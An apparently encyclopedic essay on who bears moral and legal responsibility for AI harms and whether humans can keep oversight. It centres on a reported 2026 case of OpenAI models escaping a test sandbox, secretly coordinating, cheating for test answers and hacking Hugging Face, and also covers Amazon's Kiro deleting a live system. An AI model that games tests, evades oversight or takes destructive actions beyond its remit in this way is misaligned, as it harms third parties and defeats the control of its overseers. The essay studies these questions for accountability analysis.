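# Moral and Legal Responsibility for AI, and Whether Humans Can Keep Ultimate Oversight

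## What it means to be responsible for an AI system's act

Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about who is responsible when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm. The most common view is that the people and companies that make and use AI systems bear ultimate responsibility, because people design, train and deploy them. "Ultimate responsibility" can mean that a human is the last party who must answer when something goes wrong, or that a human is the first source of whatever the machine did. Someone may accept one of these claims and reject the other, but both were easier to accept when machines did only what people told them to do.

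In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It ran the test on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet. Over several days the models got onto the internet anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI system had carried out from end to end. The company had detected the attack but did not know whose system it was. The system had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had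 carried out the attack and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". Press coverage described the models as having gone "rogue", as in Fatimah's (2026) *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* for the German broadcaster DW.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in late August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It reported that most of the activity came from a research model running with reduced safeguards, because the test was meant to measure its full capabilities. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Tasks from that group made up 93% of those the models discussed with one another. The models were not supposed to communicate, but they had found a place to leave messages and used it to divide up the work and share what they had found. Most already had the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they believed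 the grading program would also check how they had got it. It didn't, so the break-in did not improve their scores. OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand and believed it was secure. It now describes what happened as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

### Who stands behind an AI agent

A company can be surprised by its own product in this way because nobody writes a modern AI model line by line. In ordinary software, a programmer spells out what the machine will do. A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure changes repeatedly until the model's output scores well. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, the developer sets tasks and a rule for grading them, and behaviour that earns good grades becomes more likely. The developer does not choose the resulting habits, which can include cheating if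 cheating earns good grades. OpenAI later found that attempts to hunt for hidden files and probe the limits of tools had become more frequent during a training run behind the research model. Training had then reinforced these attempts, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the break-in.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls such systems "under-specified", meaning that they reach goals without explicit instructions for doing so, which leaves engineers less sure what the systems will do. This uncertainty matters more when a model becomes an AI agent, which pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. An agent can cause damage directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer stays on the screen until a person acts on it.

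Several parties are involved in what any AI agent does. A developer builds the model, a deployer uses it in a product or organisation, and a user gives it a task. Often an employer also assigns somebody to watch it. When a hospital buys a diagnostic system, the software firm is the developer, the hospital is the deployer, and a doctor may be both the user and the person who is supposed to catch the errors. The Hugging Face case is simpler because OpenAI built the models, ran them, set the task and employed the people who were watching. But dozens of OpenAI employees may have had some part in the decisions. The supplier of the software whose flaw let the models out was also involved, as was Hugging Face, whose own systems had flaws. Writers on technology call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people influence the result that it becomes hard to say fairly what any one of them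 did.

### Four senses of one word

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsible": causal responsibility, role-responsibility, liability-responsibility and capacity-responsibility. Porter and colleagues at the University of York build on his list with the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The user of the formula specifies who or what A is (an AI system, an individual or an institution), what O is (a machine's output, a person's decision or omission, or a consequence such as an injury) and which sense of "responsible" is meant. Porter and colleagues make moral responsibility a separate category and leave out capacity because they assume the people involved have it. Capacity should stay on the list for the Hugging Face case, because one of the disputes is whether the agents have it.

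Causal responsibility means having brought about the outcome, even as one cause among several. The York group suggest a test from legal scholarship, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. One such set for the break-in contains the agents' actions, the flaw in the supplier's software, the weaknesses at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's choice to run the test without the monitoring it used elsewhere. Without any one of these, the others would probably not have been enough. OpenAI estimates that its existing monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. All four therefore count as causes. Calling the agents a cause implies nothing about their minds, since a storm can also be causally responsible for a shipwreck.

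Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that go with a position. The agents had a task, but Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but not moral or legal duties. In this case, people had the duties of containing the test, watching it, and passing on warnings. The York group add that a duty is fair only if it is clearly stated, suits the context, is one the person can perform, and does not clash with their other duties. OpenAI seems not to have made the duties clear enough. One of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, yet the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know the extent of this activity. The company has since written clearer rules on when to raise an alarm and who may stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes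 that the alarm is false.

Liability-responsibility, in law, means being open to punishment or to an order to pay. No court can impose either on the agents, which are not legal persons anywhere, but OpenAI can be sued. By the end of September it faced a class action in a San Francisco court, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The claimants allege that the break-in violated California's computer-fraud statute and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "We strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If he is right, the lack of intent matters more for some kinds of liability than for others. In *A view from DC*, an opinion column for a privacy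 professionals' association, Zweifel-Keegan argues that American consumer-protection law covers what a company's agents do, while criminal hacking law may not.

The party that contributed most to a harm does not always bear the most liability. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. As Porter and colleagues point out, she alone carried criminal liability. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although investigators had documented engineering failures at the company.

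Capacity-responsibility means having the abilities, such as understanding, reasoning and self-control, that a person needs to be a proper target of blame. OpenAI's staff clearly have them, but it is uncertain whether the agents do. In extracts OpenAI published from the agents' written reasoning, one agent noted that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and went ahead. Another called what the other agents were doing "clearly unethical" and took no part. This may show understanding and self-control, or it may be what a system produces after learning from a great deal of human writing about right and wrong. The York group argue that AI systems are not moral agents because they "cannot choose not to act as they do". The refusals make that claim harder to take for granted, but differences in behaviour between agents do not show that any one of them could have acted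 otherwise.

### Blame, and its two conditions

On a view that goes back to Aristotle, moral responsibility for an outcome requires control and knowledge as well as having helped to cause it. The control condition is that the person could in practice have chosen not to bring the outcome about, which someone under duress could not. The knowledge condition is that the person was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the outcome. Porter and colleagues hold that an act meeting both conditions is attributable to the person, and that others may fairly ask the person for reasons. Blame in the full sense, with resentment and demands for an apology, also requires that the person fell short of a duty or of the care they owed to others. A surgeon who loses a patient in a risky but well-judged operation has to explain the decision but does not deserve blame.

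OpenAI's people had full control over the decisions to run the test and to do so without the usual monitoring. They had much less control over what the agents did in the following days, because they did not know it was happening.

The knowledge condition is harder to settle. The agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about, and hardly anyone could have predicted that they would end up inside Hugging Face. But a person can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. Agents had already reached the internet against OpenAI's wishes in May, so it was easy to foresee that they might do so again. OpenAI concedes, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. According to Duball, the *New York Times* reported that staff concerns about the security of the company's models had gone unheeded months before the break-in.

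The case is awkward because control and knowledge may have belonged to different people. Those who saw the signs in May may have had no power to stop the tests, and those who let the tests resume in July did not understand what the signs meant. The York group treat a company's moral agency as reducible to that of its members. On that view, a company could escape blame altogether because its staff did not know what their colleagues were doing, which seems far too convenient. A partial answer is that whoever set up the reporting lines could have set up better ones. Where that answer fails, and nobody had both the control and the knowledge needed to be responsible for a harm that still seems to call for blame, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.

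### Where law and morality part

Legislators and judges use legal liability to punish and prevent harmful conduct and to decide who pays for a loss. Criminal law serves mainly to protect the public, and it normally requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, as well as a forbidden act. Civil law settles what private parties owe one another. In English-speaking countries, the most common basis for civil liability is negligence, where a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of the duty. Negligence is much like moral fault, but other rules are not, because they make people liable even if they weren't careless.

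*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) traces the distinction between legality and morality to Immanuel Kant. For Kant, legality concerned whether a person's conduct outwardly conforms to their duty, while morality concerned whether they act because it is their duty. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only for fear of inspectors meets the standard of legality but not that of morality.

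Someone can therefore be legally responsible without being morally responsible, or the reverse. Suppose a delivery firm hires a driver with a spotless record, trains her well and keeps the van in good order, but she glances at her phone and hits a cyclist. The firm did nothing wrong, but in most legal systems it must pay, because employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work. By contrast, a man who tells his sister he is too ill to come to their mother's funeral and then goes fishing has broken no law, but she has every reason to resent it.

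The same holds for OpenAI. A court could order it to compensate Hugging Face's users without finding that anyone at the company deserved blame, or dismiss the claim even if several people there did. Fourie's statement that nobody has ascribed the agents' unauthorised acts to the company or its developers seems too strong. OpenAI has said that its models carried out the acts and that its own safeguards and response fell short, and the claimants in San Francisco want it to pay. Whether any of this makes OpenAI liable remains open.

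The distinction was soon tested in public when President Donald Trump and leading figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House on 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to study the auditors' reports. Among other things, the controls are supposed to stop models from hacking into systems.

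In Hart's terms, the signatories took on a role-responsibility and will deserve blame if they break their word. The word "binding" does not settle whether anyone could also take them to court. That depends on a statute, a contract or an authority with power to act, and so far there is none. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* calls the accord "not legally enforceable", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Two weeks later Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a broadly favourable commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, still described a voluntary document. According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Even the moral undertaking is modest, since the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised them before, as Rugaber and colleagues note.

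The promise may still matter indirectly in court. A regulator could argue that a company deceives its customers if it advertises safety controls it does not have. A claimant suing for negligence could cite the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does. In both cases, liability would come from existing laws, and the broken promise would only help prove the claim.

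## The argument that makers and users answer because people build machines

The view that people bear ultimate responsibility for AI systems usually rests on a short argument:

1. Whatever an AI system does results from human choices to design, train, release and use it.
2. People who knowingly make such choices answer for the results.
3. The machine cannot answer for itself.
4. So responsibility rests finally with the makers and users.

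The first two premises make people responsible, and the third rules out holding the machine responsible. If a machine could answer for itself, its makers might still have to answer too, just as two burglars both answer for the same burglary. Nor does a machine's inability to answer show that any person must. Lightning cannot answer for a house fire, but it doesn't follow that a person must answer for it. The argument therefore depends heavily on which results premise 2 covers. If it covers only the kinds of result that people could reasonably have foreseen, it is easy to accept, but nobody will answer for some harms. If it covers every result, someone will answer for every harm, but people must answer for things they had no way of expecting.

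"Finally" in the conclusion has the same two senses as "ultimate". In the last-party sense, a harmed person's demand for an explanation or money may pass from the user to the deployer to the developer, but it has to stop at a person or company. A society can adopt that rule without any theory of where the machine's act came from.

In the first-source sense, the act began with people, and the machine only carried out what they had put into it. But if an act belongs to whoever shaped the agent, then an engineer's acts belong to her parents and teachers, and theirs to the people who shaped them. The act belongs to the engineer rather than to those who shaped her only if she has something the machine lacks, such as the ability to choose for reasons. So the first-source claim depends on premise 3 and cannot be used to prove it.

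### Who holds the view

In September 2010 a group of British academics and robotics specialists met to discuss robots in the real world and drew up five rules. They meant the first three as corrections to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, object that Asimov's laws address robots as if they were people, when the law should address the humans who design and use them. Their second rule begins "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents". If a robot's actions break the law, they write, the legal and moral responsibility always belongs to one or more human beings.

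The group's fifth rule is that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot, perhaps through a register like the one that names a keeper for every car in Britain. This is responsibility in the last-party sense. The keeper need not have built the car or been driving it, but an injured person knows whom to approach first. Such a register could have helped Hugging Face in July 2026, when it did not know whose AI had attacked it.

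Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and member of the group, sums up the view as "Authorship yields responsibility". Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, explains that the members worried about how eagerly people identify with machines, because companies and governments could exploit the confusion by setting up robots as the responsible party. Bryson also treats premise 3 as something people should keep true, reasoning that robots are property and owning a person is wrong, so nobody should build a robot that is a person. This is advice about what to build, and Bryson acknowledges that the principles do not try to settle what is possible. They therefore offer little help if somebody ignores the advice.

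The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that a computer system is a component of human action. A designer builds purposes into it, and a user puts them into effect. Johnson holds that the system is not morally neutral, because its design shapes what the user does, but that it is not a moral agent either, because it forms no intentions of its own. Other writers have put the duty on whoever deploys the machine. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* describes an alternative to Asimov's laws of robotics by the researchers Murphy and Woods. Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

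Governments have endorsed the view as well. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) asks states to ensure that they can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system to people or existing legal entities such as companies. It allows people to hand over control in limited settings, but the decision to do so remains theirs, and they stay accountable for it.

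US officials have used this argument to oppose new safety rules. On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). The following week he called the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of the OpenAI management", according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (2026).

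Senator Josh Hawley starts from the same idea but wants a new law. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September that AI agents are "a product", and that if a company makes one recklessly and it does serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Hawley reads premise 2 more narrowly than Bessent, whose words cover everything the creators build and not only what they build recklessly.

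LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley also complained that AI executives announce that their product is out of control and then immediately say "we're not responsible for it". In public, at least, the companies have accepted a version of the view. Roll Call reports that the accord several of them signed at the White House the day before the hearing contains the sentence "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That gives each company a duty but doesn't settle who is responsible if a company does its duty and somebody gets hurt anyway.

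Premise 3 has the most support among philosophers. Buddeberg reports in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that most of them deny that AI systems can bear responsibility, because the systems lack freedom, the ability to act for reasons, and higher-level intentionality (roughly, the ability to have thoughts about thoughts). The legal scholar Ulgen adds in *A ‘Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach’ to Legal Responsibility for AI* that no moral or legal sanction would be effective against a machine, even one that could assess right and wrong.

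If they are right, then, as Boddington (2016) points out in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, people who use robots are replacing responsible agents with machines that are not responsible. When a bank replaces a loan officer with a computer system, it loses someone who could have explained a refusal and taken the blame for an unfair one. Premise 3 leaves open who takes over that part of the job.

### Making, controlling and profiting

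People who say that makers must answer often have three different grounds in mind: the makers caused the system to exist, they can control it, and they profit from the risk. Bryson's remark about authorship relies on the first. In Pringle's report, Bessent relies on the second when he says that the AI companies "can slow down any time they want to". In the same interview, he relies on the third when he calls a release from liability "good business for them, bad business for the American people".

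Many people help create a system, including the suppliers of the chips and the academics whose methods the developer borrowed, and none of them can later undo having done so. Fewer people control it, and control can pass from one person to another. A night-shift engineer who can stop an agent has a duty to do so even if she wrote none of its code, and her responsibility ends with her shift. But someone who loses control through carelessness is still responsible for the carelessness.

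Profit has more to do with who should pay for harm than with who deserves blame. It seems unfair for a company to keep the earnings from a risky product while strangers bear the losses. But a pensioner whose fund holds shares in the company also profits, and nobody would resent her for what the product did.

In the Hugging Face case, all three grounds applied to OpenAI, which built and ran the models and stood to gain from knowing what they could do. Bessent could therefore blame its management without saying which ground he meant. Most AI systems involve several parties, so the grounds can apply to different people.

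### From a hammer to a trained model

If a man hits his neighbour with a hammer, the injury results partly from the manufacturer's choices, and the manufacturer knows that people occasionally use hammers this way. Even so, only the man answers for the blow. The hammer was sound and useful, and his decision made it dangerous. Boden and colleagues make the same comparison with knives, which people use to spread butter and to stab each other. So premise 2 is too broad even for simple tools. It needs an exception for when someone else deliberately misuses a sound product.

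When a toy is defective, its maker is responsible. Suppose a teddy bear's eye comes off and a toddler chokes on it. The parents used the bear as intended, while the company chose how to attach the eye, could have tested it and earned money from the sale. The company is responsible even if nobody at the factory knew about this particular bear, because everyone in the trade knows that small parts come loose. Bryson has this sort of case in mind when holding that a robot's manufacturer is exactly as responsible for the machine working to specification as the maker of a car or a power tool.

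The comparison is less exact for a trained model, because nobody can fully specify how one should behave. An eye that falls off has plainly failed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, possibly with habits that OpenAI's training had reinforced. OpenAI surely did not want them to do what they did, but it is harder to say which part was defective. A court or a critic would have to decide what the public was entitled to expect.

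Children are the most difficult case for the argument. Parents knowingly have a child and spend years shaping her with praise and punishment, much as a developer shapes a model with good and bad grades. They know that some children grow up to hurt people. But if their daughter robs a bank at 30, hardly anyone thinks they must answer for the robbery, unless they taught her to steal or ignored clear warnings while they could still do something. Making and shaping an agent is therefore not enough to make a person answerable for everything the agent later does. A reader who commented on Bryson's essay similarly predicted that a robot would rebel "like any teenager".

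One explanation is that the parents aren't responsible because their daughter can answer for herself. If so, the comparison won't help AI developers as long as premise 3 holds. But this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a grown man injures a stranger during his first psychotic episode. He may not deserve blame, but it doesn't follow that his parents do. They aren't responsible, at least partly because they no longer control him and had no reason to expect the episode. A developer could likewise argue that it no longer controls a model it has released and had no reason to expect the harm.

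Defenders of the argument reply that a developer chose to be in that position and can often get out of it. A company that makes a product for sale can test it first, withhold it if the tests go badly, and recall it if problems appear later. Parents have none of these options. They would also wrong a grown daughter if they kept her under their control, because she has a right to run her own life. If a machine has no such right, its maker may restrict it for as long as it exists, and is responsible for any decision to lift those restrictions.

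This reply seems right for most commercial products, but withholding a model from customers does not prevent it from doing damage during testing, as OpenAI's research model did. The reply's defenders should therefore say that a developer can decline to build or run a system, as well as to sell it.

Competition complicates the reply too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. According to FedScoop, he also asked the federal government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between them. Bessent described the request as an exemption from liability, and OpenAI had once backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI. Hawley described it as an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. An antitrust exemption would let companies agree to slow down but would still leave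 them liable for harm their products cause. Bessent is right that any one company can slow down without permission. Doing so may prevent little harm if its rivals carry on, but each company still decides for itself whether to keep going.

An employee is different again, because the employer did not make her. A firm hires an adult whose character other people formed, directs her work and earns money from it. If she cheats a customer to meet a sales target, she answers for the fraud, and the firm may well have to answer for setting a target that encouraged it. The firm's responsibility comes from control and profit, so a business that merely deploys somebody else's AI system cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not build the system. The firm does not answer for her private conduct, such as a quarrel with her neighbour. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems to finish its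 assigned task, the break-in is more like the fraud than the quarrel, even if nobody told the agent to do it.

A trained model has something in common with each of the others except perhaps the hammer. Like a toy, it has a maker who can test it and often withdraw it. Like a child, it is trained through reward, and the training affects how it acts in situations nobody imagined. Like an employee, it takes instructions and works for somebody's benefit, though it has no wages from which to pay for the damage. Premise 1 is true of it in the sense that nothing it did would have happened without human choices, but it doesn't follow that anybody chose the particular act. OpenAI can be responsible for the attack on Hugging Face even though nobody at the company ordered it, but the responsibility then has to come from something the company did or failed to do beyond building the agents.

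Taking part in making or using an AI system is not enough to make someone responsible for the harm it causes, as the child and the hammer show. Ulgen is therefore too quick to argue that any harm can be attributed to existing people and companies because human beings take part in designing, developing and deploying these systems. Ulgen's own proposal to give people duties at each stage of a system's life has a better basis, because a person who breaks such a duty has done something to answer for. One such duty is not to deploy a system in uncontrolled settings where it is very likely to hurt people.

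### Developer, deployer and user

The argument's conclusion covers both makers and users but does not divide responsibility between them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that American law has not clearly done so either. The British principles offer a rough division. Designers have to think ahead, because a robot may learn and change its behaviour. Users may make it do things its designers did not foresee, and an owner sometimes has to supervise the user, as when a parent buys a robot to play with a child. If a malfunction comes partly from the design and partly from the user's modifications, Boden and colleagues expect the designer and the user to share the fault.

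Hawley's planned bill would similarly make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says that the companies building the most advanced models are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that those that host or deploy the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

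A sensible moral test is who could have prevented the harm with reasonable effort, given what they knew or should have known. Suppose a developer has tested a diagnostic system only on adults, and a hospital uses it on children. The hospital is most responsible if the developer clearly stated this limit, but the developer is if it failed to mention it. The doctor who accepted the wrong diagnosis may also be at fault, but only if she had a fair chance of catching it. Buddeberg argues that a human reviewer must understand how the system works, be able to weigh the moral and legal considerations, and have enough time to do so. A doctor with 20 seconds for each scan does not meet those conditions, and whoever set that pace should be held responsible.

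If the developer and the hospital were both careless, each may deserve as much blame as if the other had been careful. Compensation does have to be divided, since the patient should collect it only once, and practical questions then matter more. Under the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee has summarised, the developer would be the main target, and a deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Even then, the deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer were available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The developer's solvency does not affect who deserves blame, but it matters to someone looking for the last party who can pay.

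The line between maker and user is also less clear for generative AI than for a toy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* points out that the design and the user's input together produce the output. Suppose a manager tells an agent to get a competitor's price list by Friday, whatever it takes, and the agent hacks into the competitor's server. The manager did not ask for a crime, but people often talk like this, and a developer should expect them to. The manager should have been more careful with an agent that could act on her words, and the developer should have built one that did not take them literally.

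Buddeberg would extend responsibility further, to users and the public. On this view, which draws on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young, everyone shares a responsibility to find out how AI affects people, discuss it and press for better rules. The obvious danger is that people will each leave this duty to others. Buddeberg answers that the shared duty adds to individual responsibility rather than replacing it. It is best understood as forward-looking, and it helps little in deciding who owes what to a particular victim.

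Responsibility is especially hard to divide for open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, lets anyone download the model, run it on their own computers and train it further, perhaps to remove its refusals to help with crimes. The developer is still a cause of whatever the copies do, but it can't stop or recall them, and it may not earn anything from them. The person who modifies the model now controls that version, and the profit may go to a third party who builds a service on it.

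A developer that had to answer for everything strangers did with its model would have a strong reason not to publish it. The British group saw the difficulty with open source in 2010. Its members were "all very much in favour" of open-source software, but wondered what would happen if "script kiddies", unskilled people who attack computers with other people's tools, had robots to play with, and concluded that they needed help thinking about it. Bessent faces the same problem. At the hearing where he said creators should be liable for what they build and generate, he also called for more American open-source models, according to FedScoop.

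The developer is probably responsible for the decision to publish and for the dangers it could have foreseen at the time, but not for everything that happens afterwards. Somebody who deliberately trains a downloaded model to attack hospitals is like the man with the hammer, and bears most of the blame. But the developer cannot use its lack of control as an excuse, since it gave up that control on purpose. Because it can never recall the model, it has reason to test it more thoroughly before publication than a model it could switch off.

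This still leaves accidents. Suppose a small firm trains an open-weight model on its customers' letters and unknowingly weakens the model's safeguards. The firm could have tested for this, and the developer could have warned about it. But if neither had good reason to expect it, and the model then hurts somebody, perhaps nobody deserves blame.

### Where critics attack the argument

Premise 2 is open to challenge if a harm was truly unforeseeable, because nobody knowingly chose to risk it. The premise is also weaker if people lose the ability to understand, correct and stop the systems they have built, because control was one of the main grounds for holding them responsible.

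Critics of premise 1 accept that human choices lie behind every AI system, but deny that those choices fully explain what it does. If an AI system can be an intentional agent, or even have free will, then some of its acts might originate with the system itself, unlike the blows of a hammer. This possibility also casts doubt on premise 3, but a critic of that premise must also show that an agent can deserve blame when someone else designed its motives.

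Law can avoid some of these disputes. Civil courts often do not need premise 2, because they can award compensation without blame. A criminal court, however, may be unable to convict anyone if no person had a guilty mind. A legislature could make premise 3 false in law by declaring AI systems legal persons that can own money and be sued for it.

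## Whether people can keep final control of AI systems

Makers and users are responsible partly because they can control what they make and use. It is hard to say in general whether they can still control AI systems, because "oversight" covers at least four powers, and a person or company can have one without the others.

### Four kinds of oversight

When a firm uses an AI agent to pay its bills, a clerk may have to approve each payment before the agent sends it. Or the agent may pay on its own while a supervisor watches the payments and steps in when one looks odd. Somebody may also have a switch that stops the agent. The firm's directors, who decided to use the agent, can go back to paying bills by hand.

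Any of these can fail while the others work. The clerk may approve every payment with care, but if the firm has let go everyone who knew how to pay bills without the agent, the directors can no longer realistically withdraw it. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a different problem at Amazon in December 2025. Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a defect in a service that shows customers what they spend on cloud computing. Kiro deleted the live system to rebuild it, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon required two people to approve a human engineer's changes, but it had never extended the rule to agents' decisions. The company still had full control over whether to use Kiro and what Kiro could access, but nobody approved the deletion, and it was over before anyone could step in.

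People also deliberately trade one kind of oversight for another. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had largely moved from approving its actions to watching them. This may well be sensible, since someone who has to approve hundreds of harmless steps will probably stop reading them. But an interruption comes after an action has begun, so it only helps if a person can notice the action in time and undo it.

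### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to say how much control is enough comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. A common demand was to keep a human operator "in the loop", taking part in each decision to attack. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that critics thought this too loose because the operator often has little information and little time, and people tend to accept whatever an automated system proposes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that having a person in the loop guarantees nothing if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. Campaigners and diplomats therefore began to ask for "meaningful" human control, without agreeing on what that was.

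*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines meaningful human control by building on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people control their own acts. On that account, a person must decide in a way that would respond to a strong reason to do otherwise, and this way of deciding must be the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot go outside even to rescue somebody fails the first requirement. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but fails the second requirement because the reasons are somebody else's. The paper treats a machine as part of the process by which people act, and applies both requirements to people and machine together.

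The result is two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The system must be one that would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different, and usually getting things right is not enough. In one experiment the paper cites, a program learned to distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies very well, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

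The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver can't control the car when he hits somebody, but his responsibility traces back to when he was sober and chose to drink, knowing that he would drive.

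Neither condition requires anyone to approve each act, or even to watch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon could attack without an operator and still be under meaningful human control, although they doubt that military commanders understand such weapons well enough yet. Control also doesn't make a system good. If a commander knows that a weapon can't tell soldiers from civilians and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, the weapon is doing what she wants, and she is plainly to blame.

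A driver-assistance system shows how both conditions can fail. It keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance while the driver supervises. The driver doesn't want to hit anything, and the car's behaviour fits this reason as long as the system recognises what is ahead. In 2016 a driver died after such a system mistook a large white truck for the sky. The system did not track the driver's reasons in that situation, even if it handled ordinary traffic well. Engineers can improve the sensors, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that planners can also change the road, for instance by giving automated cars a separate lane if the cars cannot deal safely with cyclists.

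Tracing fails if the engineers know about the problem with trucks but think the driver is responsible for what happens on the road, while the driver accepts responsibility but overestimates what the car can do. The condition requires someone to have both the knowledge and the acceptance of responsibility, and a warning in the manual is not enough to achieve that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want research into what drivers can actually do when they suddenly have to take over, followed by training and licensing based on the findings.

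An AI agent is harder to assess when it delegates. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, warns that a person may give a task to an agent that divides it among thousands of subagents, and that by the time the work is finished, no human can easily reconstruct what happened.

Tracking can fail whenever a person or an agent delegates work. For example, a marketing manager might ask an agent for a list of likely customers and assume that it will respect people's privacy. The agent asks one subagent for names and another for phone numbers. Both may do exactly what the agent asked without taking the manager's concern for privacy into account. The system tracks that concern only if a subagent would stop on finding that the phone numbers came from a stolen database.

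Tracing may be more feasible than Weinstock's warning suggests. It is enough that the person who set up the agent knew it would delegate, knew what the subagents could access, and accepted that she would have to answer for the result. Nobody has to follow every step. Medsker and Virmani call for unalterable logs of what each agent does. These would help an investigator, but they can't provide an understanding that nobody had at the time.

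The difficulty is how much she has to understand. Nobody knows everything a trained model can do, so requiring full understanding would rule out every AI agent. But if a little understanding is enough, anyone who has skimmed the documentation meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a threshold for how reliably a system must respond to the facts. Understanding seems to need a threshold too, and it should probably be higher for an agent that can move money or delete data than for one that can only draft letters.

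### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it goes wrong, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, choose not to use the system in a particular case, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article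 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

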